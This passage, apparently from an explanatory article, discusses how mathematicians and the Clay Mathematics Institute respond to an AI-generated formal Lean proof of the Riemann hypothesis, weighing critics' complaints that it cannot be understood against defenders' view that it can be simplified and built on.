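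The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, has not decided what to do. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and do not mention AI. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC. He said conversations were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* in early December.

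A Lean certificate doesn't satisfy these rules by itself, because it isn't a publication and doesn't show who deserves the money. The institute would have to decide whether a person can earn the prize by choosing the strategy when a program supplied steps that the person could not explain.

### Proofs that nobody can explain

Several mathematicians think the proof adds little in its present form. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?", and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and said Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes both. Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not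 fully understand.

Eugenia Cheng went further in The Observer and questioned whether the result was mathematics. She compared it to inventing a helicopter that could fly to the top of Everest, a great achievement but one that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

Until recently, mathematicians had little reason to separate checking that a theorem was true from understanding why. The only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, which usually taught the checker something about why the theorem held. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, so he expects the proof to satisfy him too, but he still has to do the work of understanding it.

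Defenders reply that the work can now begin. Unlike a helicopter, which leaves no path up the mountain, a formal proof contains every step, so people can shorten it, take it apart and reuse the pieces. Within ten days of the release, Sernau's team had removed nearly all of the excess code and Rubinstein had found the 15-step outline. Tao pointed out that people can also consult a human author. Hundreds of papers had worked out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

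The critics are right about the code as Alpöge released it, because nobody can understand a proof by reading 17 million lines. This also makes originality hard to judge, since only people who understand the proof can say which of its ideas are new. Months can pass before anyone can show that a proof is original.

An earlier result suggests that AI proofs can lead to further human work once someone has explained them. In August 2026 Claude proved that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, when the previous best was a little over 40%. According to Anthropic, this was an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied Claude's argument, worked out how it related to earlier research and published a paper.

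Other mathematicians soon built on the two-thirds result. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include a different proof by Lamzouri, from September, and a slight improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård, from October. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros on the line, but it does not supersede these papers entirely. They also show that the zeros they count are simple, meaning that none is a repeated root, and the Riemann hypothesis does not imply that.
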